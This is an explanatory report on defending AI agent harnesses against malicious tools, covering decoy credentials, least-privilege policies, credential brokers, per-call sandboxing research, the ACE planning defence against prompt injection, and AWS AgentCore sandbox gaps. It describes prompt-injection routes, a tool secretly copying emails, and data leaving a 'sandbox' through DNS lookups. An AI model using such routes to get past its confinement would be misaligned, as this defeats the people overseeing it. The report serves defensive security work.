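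Tracing a recorded event to the exact tool call is harder than tracing it to the session. King and colleagues put each session in its own container with its own recorder. In a check with 30 sessions, three running at a time, none of the 8,240 recorded events was assigned to the wrong session. King and colleagues leave open how to trace events to single calls. A local MCP server often handles many calls in one long-running process, so the system record alone may not show which call led it to open `.env`.

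The harness could start a new process for every call. This would suit `tidy_spacing`, which keeps no state between documents, but not a tool that has to keep a database connection open. If a process handles more than one call, the harness has to give each call an identifier and pass it to the tool's processes and logs. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes a log entry that links each call to its session, the agent's plan and the permission that allowed it. The identifier should come from the harness or the kernel, because a malicious tool could write a false one in its own log.

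Some newer systems block a suspicious system call before it takes effect. Examples include *AgentBouncer* (2026) and Argus, which is described in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026).

### Network alerts and indicators of compromise

Network alerts are most useful when they are based on what a particular tool needs. In King and colleagues' test of Falco, a general rule about connections to unusual ports (the numbered channels that network services use) fired in 4.6% of harmless sessions and 13.4% of malicious ones. If 16 sessions in 10,000 were malicious, only about one alert in 215 would come from a malicious session. A rule for `tidy_spacing` could be much stricter and flag every connection, because that tool never needs the network.

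Investigators who discover an attack often publish *indicators of compromise*, which are traces the attack leaves, such as network addresses, file names and hashes. For example, after an attack on npm packages in August 2026, GitGuardian published the hashes of two malicious files. Anyone could then search their computers for those files.

A match with a known indicator, such as a file hash or network address, is strong evidence of an infection, but finding no match is only weak evidence of safety. Upwind's *npm Malware Built for CI/CD and Cloud Compromise* reports several versions of one piece of malware that worked alike but had different hashes. Network addresses can change too. The first victims are infected before indicators are available, so they can only use them afterward to search old records.

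Companies therefore need to keep those records long enough to cover a whole attack. The fake Paperclip skills, for example, were harmful for 22 days. A company that kept two weeks of logs could not have checked the first week of the attack, even if it had started checking on the day the skills were removed.

### Decoy credentials

A *decoy credential*, also called a honeytoken or canary token, is a fake key that raises an alarm when someone tries to use it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so false alarms should be rare. According to *PHANTOM* (2026), decoys also reveal thefts that nobody noticed at the time, because the alarm goes off when the thief later tries the key. They could therefore catch a malicious tool that had passed every scan and audit.

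*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives a simple formula for the chance of catching a thief who picks one key at random. With $m$ real keys, $k$ decoys and a probability $\beta$ that the alarm fails, it is

$$\frac{k}{m+k}\,(1-\beta).$$

With three real keys, seven decoys and a reliable alarm, the chance is 70%. Information stealers usually take every key they find, and a thief who tries them all will use a decoy, though perhaps only after using a real key. A thief who can recognise the decoys will avoid them, so the formula no longer applies. *PHANTOM* warns that generic decoys are easy to recognise because real keys usually contain names and settings specific to their organisation.

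Decoys should also be in more than one place, since at least one version of Atomic Stealer ignores `.env`.

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, has thousands of decoys in its code and systems. Its *Grafana security update* (2025) reports that one of them set off an alarm on 26 April 2025, after an intruder used a flaw in an automated GitHub job to steal some of the company's tokens. Staff cancelled the tokens and searched their logs for changes to code, use of credentials and access to live systems. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) reports that the investigation ended on 12 May without finding any altered code or exposed customer data. The attack didn't involve an agent's tool, but a tool that steals keys would set off the same alarm when the thief tried a decoy.

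Early detection did not prevent a breach at Grafana Labs. The company detected a malicious npm package on 11 May 2026 and quickly replaced many tokens, but it missed one, which the attackers used to get in.

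## How can damage be limited when malicious code runs?

Malicious code can misuse only the access it has. The *principle of least privilege* is to give each program just the access its job requires, which for `tidy_spacing` is almost nothing. An operating system can enforce such limits even if no scan or monitor has recognised the tool as malicious.

### A policy for the text-cleaning tool

Until now, `tidy_spacing` has opened `report.txt` itself. It needs less access if the harness opens the document, passes the text to the tool and saves the text that comes back. The tool's policy can then be very short:

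- It may read the text that the harness supplies and return text.
- It may read its own program files, but no others, and it may not write to any file.
- It may not use the network.
- It may not start other programs.

The harness also starts the tool without the user's environment variables, since those may contain credentials.

| Rule | Harmful actions it stops |
|---|---|
| No other files | Reading keys or the agent's memory, deleting or encrypting documents, saving stolen text for later |
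| No network | Sending data away, using stolen credentials, downloading malware |
| No new programs | Launching a trojan bundled with the tool, giving an attacker a command line |

Together, these rules stop 10 of the 13 harmful behaviours that Hu and colleagues list. Limits on running time and hardware use would contain the other three, which are taking over the main processor, taking over the graphics processor and replying slowly.

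The policy has to apply from the moment the process starts. If the harness applied it only during tool calls, start-up code like that in MIOU's fake MCP servers would run without limits. The policy also helps with the tool update gap. An unreviewed update to `tidy_spacing` that tried to steal keys would still fail, provided the update couldn't change the policy.

The tool could still damage the text itself, for example by changing a price in a contract or adding an instruction for the model to follow. For this tool, the harness can check for that. Let $s$ be an operation that deletes every space and line break. If the tool received text $x$ and returned text $y$, an honest result satisfies

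$$s(x) = s(y).$$

A changed price or an added sentence would fail the equality check. Few tools allow such a simple check. A summariser, for example, is supposed to change most of the words.

### Why an email tool is harder to confine

An email tool needs both private data and a network connection, so no policy can remove either without making it useless.

| | `tidy_spacing` | Email tool |
|---|---|---|
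| Private data | The text of one document | Messages, attachments and recipients' addresses |
| Network | None | The email service |
| Credential | None | A key that can send email |
| Harm still possible | Altered text | Secret copies, altered messages and unwanted emails |

The `postmark-mcp` attack would have worked even under a strict version of this policy, because it sent its hidden copies of emails through Postmark, the one service the package had to contact.

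To stop this theft, a trusted program has to check the outgoing message. It could compare the recipients with those in the model's tool call and refuse any extra address. A general-purpose sandbox doesn't do this because it controls access to files and networks, and has no rule about who should receive an email.

### The main controls

The first step is usually to run each tool in its own process, so that the operating system can give it different permissions from the harness. A *container* gives a process its own restricted view of files and networks, but containers on the same machine share a kernel, and a serious flaw in that kernel could let malicious code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes escape harder. Running a tool on a separate computer protects the files on the user's laptop, but not the data the agent sends to the tool.

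File rules should control reading and writing separately. A tool that checks code for errors may need to read a whole project without changing it, while a tool that makes thumbnails may need to write to only one folder.

Network rules usually list the permitted destinations. MIOU's servers, for instance, were supposed to contact a cryptocurrency exchange. A list containing only that exchange would probably have stopped them from downloading their payload. But one destination can offer many services. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* that reading a social media post and publishing one can involve the same domain. An agent with sensitive data in its context might safely read a post but not publish one.

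Credentials need limits on what they allow and how long they last. A key for the email tool could allow it to send messages from one address but not read the inbox, and could expire after an hour. A thief would have little time to use a stolen key, but the tool can still do harm with the key before it expires.

It is safer not to give the tool the key at all. A *credential broker* is a service that uses a secret on another program's behalf without revealing it:

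1. The email tool sends its message to the broker without a key.
2. The broker checks the destination, the type of request and the recipients.
3. The broker adds the key and forwards the request to the email service.
4. The broker returns the result, with any credentials removed.

Malicious code in the tool then has no key to steal. It can still use the broker to send a harmful email, so the check in step 2 matters as much as keeping the key secret. The broker also has to run outside the tool's process, under an account that the tool can't control.

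### What coding agents' sandboxes cover

Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't cover local MCP servers, including those in plugins, so their start-up code runs unrestricted too. A user who has switched the sandbox on could reasonably assume it covers these servers.

Running all of Claude Code in a container closes this gap, but the agent still needs the project's files and often some credentials, and every tool in the same container may be able to reach them. A separate sandbox for each tool would give better protection but take more work to set up.

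Anthropic's sandbox software can cover more than shell commands. Adam and colleagues tested it around a whole MCP server, with one fixed policy. The policy prevented the server from writing to the wrong folder, but it also blocked a change the user wanted to make to their command-line start-up settings. It didn't prevent two leaks over the network, because the server was allowed to use the network for legitimate work.

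A policy for a whole server has to allow everything that any of its tools might legitimately do. If one tool formats text and another publishes code, the formatter gets the network access that only the publishing tool needs.

### The Brown University system

Adam and colleagues, at Brown University, designed a system that sets different limits for each tool call. It relies on changes to both the tool and the harness:

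1. The tool's developer wraps each action that affects the outside world, such as writing a file, in a small sandbox from a trusted library.
2. A program analyses the tool's code and lists its possible effects. The researchers call this list a *synopsis*. The analysis also checks that the developer used the sandboxes and that the code can't change their settings.
3. The tool server sends the synopsis to the harness when they connect.
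4. Before each call, the harness compares the synopsis with the user's policy and blocks the call if it could have a forbidden effect outside a sandbox.
5. If the harness allows the call, it sends the sandbox settings along with the request. When the tool tries to write a file, the sandbox checks the actual location.

The code analysis and the sandboxes compensate for each other's weaknesses. Analysis can establish that a tool writes files, but often can't determine which ones, because the path is supplied when the tool is called. A sandbox has access to the path at that point, but works only if the developer has used it everywhere. For a harmless `tidy_spacing` that only receives and returns text, the synopsis would list no outside effects, and the harness could allow it under any policy. If a version read `.env` and opened a connection, its synopsis would list both effects.

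The researchers built a prototype for tools written in Rust, a programming language, and tested it in three scenarios. Each had a legitimate version and a harmful one:

- An agent saves a key in a project's settings file. In the harmful version, the model picks the wrong folder.
- An agent edits private code. In the harmful version, the editing tool also sends usage statistics to an outside server, which its description doesn't mention.
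- An agent publishes a project on GitHub. In the harmful version, the project's settings file contains a real key.

Researchers recorded sessions with two of Anthropic's small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4.5 Haiku, and replayed the messages under each of four kinds of protection.

| Protection | Legitimate versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
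| One fixed sandbox around the server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Full Brown system | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

This is a proof of concept, since six replayed sessions can't establish an error rate. Only the second scenario involves a tool that does something its description leaves out. In the other two, the tools work as described and the harm comes from how the agent uses them. Adam and colleagues report no running times, so it is also unknown how long the checks take.

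The design requires someone to supply a correct policy for each request, which the prototype takes as given. Developers also have to rewrite their tools to use the sandbox library. Many tools are written in Python or JavaScript, which are much harder to analyse reliably than Rust, so a cautious analyser would reject more legitimate calls.

A malicious developer could also send an honest-looking synopsis and run different code. To counter this, Adam and colleagues propose *remote attestation*, in which special hardware proves which program a server is running. They say a full system needs it, but their prototype doesn't include it. The analysis begins with the functions that handle tool calls, so it might miss malicious code that runs when the server starts up. An ordinary sandbox around the whole process would still be a useful second layer.

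### ACE

ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute) limits what tools can do to the agent's plan and to each other. Most agents choose each action after reading the previous tool's reply, which gives a malicious tool a chance to influence the next step. Li, Mallick and colleagues, in *ACE*, a paper for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, propose settling the plan before any tool runs:

1. A model reads the user's request, but not the list of installed tools. It invents the tools it would like to have and writes a short program that uses them.
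2. A second stage matches each imagined tool with an installed one. It considers each possible match separately, so that one tool's description can't argue against another tool.
3. ACE checks whether the finished program would send private data to a tool that shouldn't receive it.
4. The program runs, with each tool in its own container. ACE treats the tools' replies as data and doesn't let them change the program.

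For the request "summarise `file.txt`", the first stage might create a document loader and a summariser. A hostile instruction in the document may lead to a bad summary, but it can't add an email step to the program.

The check in step 3 uses labels. Each piece of data $x_i$ has a set of labels $L(x_i)$, such as medical, financial or personal, and each tool $f$ has a set $C(f)$ of labels it may receive. ACE allows the tool to receive $x_1, \dots, x_n$ only if

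$$L(x_1) \cup \dots \cup L(x_n) \subseteq C(f).$$

Suppose a program loads bank details, labelled financial, and passes them to an email tool cleared only for personal data. ACE rejects the program before it runs because the tool isn't cleared for financial data. ACE also gives a tool's output every label the tool is cleared for, in case the tool has mixed in other private data.

Li and colleagues tested ACE on InjecAgent, a collection of 1,054 prompt-injection attacks. None of the attacks made ACE run the attacker's tool. In 2,000 trials on a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, ACE ran the attacker's tool three times. The researchers don't count these as failures, because the tool suited the user's request and the injection hadn't caused ACE to choose it.

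Those three cases are the most relevant here because a malicious `tidy_spacing` also suits the user's request. ACE would therefore select it, and only the container and the limits on data would restrict its code. The benchmarks used simple simulated tools, so they don't test how well those containers would contain real malware. ACE would probably not stop `postmark-mcp` either, because an email tool has to be cleared to handle the emails it sends.

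Security also reduced how often ACE completed the task. On InjecAgent, it ran the tool the user needed in about 84% of cases with OpenAI's GPT-4o, but in only about 60% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen-2.5-72B. Another benchmark measured whether it reached the correct final result, and how much each request cost. These are the figures for GPT-4.1:

| Task | Correct results | Cost per request | Time per request |
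|---|---|---|---|
| Typing a word with one tool | 95.0% | $0.01 | 11.7 seconds |
| Typing a word with 26 tools | 80.0% | $0.27 | 21.0 seconds |
| Answering questions from a database | 85.7% | $0.10 | 14.7 seconds |

ACE needs more computation as the number of tools grows, because it may have to compare every imagined tool with many installed ones. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones would probably write better plans. But some tasks are hard to plan in advance. A programmer fixing an unfamiliar error often can't know the second step before seeing the result of the first. ACE's programs can include conditions and loops, but ACE handles only single requests, and the user has to label how sensitive each request is.

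### When a sandbox has a gap

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, is an example of confinement failing in a commercial product. Its Code Interpreter runs code that agents write. AWS originally described the interpreter's Sandbox mode as providing "complete isolation with no external access".

BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, found that code in this mode could still look up internet names through the domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as a website's into network addresses. These lookups can reach outside servers, and BeyondTrust showed that malicious code could use them to send data out and receive commands. Unit 42 independently found the same gap.

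BeyondTrust reported the gap on 1 September 2025. AWS deployed a fix in November, withdrew it, and decided in December to change the documentation instead. AWS said the service was working as expected and that Sandbox mode needed name lookups to reach Amazon S3, its file storage service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* also reports that AWS considered this intended behaviour. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and AWS closed the gap on 15 April.

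AWS's explanation was weak because access to S3 requires looking up S3's addresses, not whatever name an attacker chooses. The original description also encouraged customers to take more risk. Unit 42 notes that people often give an interpreter powerful permissions because they trust the word "sandbox".

AWS now describes Sandbox mode as having "limited external network access". For complete isolation, it recommends a third mode, VPC, which runs the interpreter inside a private network that the customer controls. According to Gebala, who writes about cloud security, VPC mode still required a DNS firewall, which filters name lookups, in April 2026.

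### When the permissions are too broad

Programs on AWS get their permissions from a *role*, which provides temporary credentials. AgentCore's starter toolkit created a role automatically, and Unit 42 found that this role gave access to far more than the new agent. An attacker who took over one agent could read the memories of every other agent in the account, download their program files and run them.

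AWS told Unit 42 that these automatic roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to the documentation. But people who don't choose a role get these by default, and some will keep them when a test project goes into production. Default roles with narrow permissions would have protected them even if they missed the warning.

In January 2026, Zenity Labs also reported the broad role. In *AgentCorruption*, Cornelißen (2026) describes Zenity's finding that an attacker conversing with one public agent could gain control of all the AgentCore agents in the same account and region. The role was unchanged on 22 June, but by 29 September AWS had removed the role's ability to call other agents, read private conversations and retrieve stored secrets. AWS maintained that Zenity had described expected behaviour.

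Short-lived credentials don't limit how long the damage lasts. The attackers' credentials would have expired within hours, but false entries they had written to an agent's memory could have remained.

Two flaws in AgentCore's Python toolkit show why isolation and permissions both matter. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a helper for installing packages could let an attacker run commands inside the interpreter. The attacker couldn't break out of the virtual machine, but if the customer had attached a role, the attacker could use its credentials from inside the machine to access other AWS services.

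| Problem | AWS's first response | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookups in Sandbox mode | A fix, later withdrawn, then new documentation | Closed the gap on 15 April 2026 |
| Broad default role | A warning in the documentation | Narrowed the role between 22 June and 29 September 2026 |
| Flaws in the package installer | Version 1.6.1, which researchers bypassed | Version 1.18.1 |

BeyondTrust recommends attaching no role when the code doesn't need other AWS services, just as `tidy_spacing` gets no credentials. AWS has since previewed a separate identity for each agent, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026). That should make narrow permissions easier to assign, but customers will still have to choose them well.

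### Approval prompts or automatic limits?

Official guidance supports the same approach. NIST, the US standards agency, includes least privilege in its general catalogue of security controls. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security advice, applies the idea to language models and warns against "excessive agency", which means giving a model's tools unnecessary functions or permissions, or letting them take high-impact actions without a person's approval. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection and should limit the harm it can do. The same reasoning applies to malicious tool code, since scanners miss some of it.

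Approval prompts are a poor substitute for these limits. Adam and colleagues note that people tire of frequent prompts and may not understand what a command will do. Li and colleagues similarly criticize IsolateGPT, an earlier system, for relying on users to control its tools.

Automatic limits apply to every call and don't depend on a person staying alert, but they can be too strict. Adam and colleagues expect users to switch off a sandbox that blocks all network access as soon as it gets in their way. A slightly looser policy that people leave on would protect them better.

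Approval prompts work best for rare decisions that a person can understand. "Allow `tidy_spacing` to use the network?" is a much better prompt than "Run `tidy_spacing`?", because a request for network access is suspicious for a spacing tool. Approval also makes sense before an agent sends money or publishes private work. For an email, the prompt should list the recipients of the final message the tool is about to send. A prompt based on the model's original request would have left out the hidden recipient that `postmark-mcp` added.

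Someone still has to write each tool's policy. The tool's author knows best what the tool needs but may be the attacker, and a language model writing the policy could misjudge an unfamiliar tool. A sensible compromise would be for the author to request permissions and the user's organisation to approve them once, with new approval required whenever an update requests more. Without reading its code, most reviewers could reject a text cleaner that requests network access.
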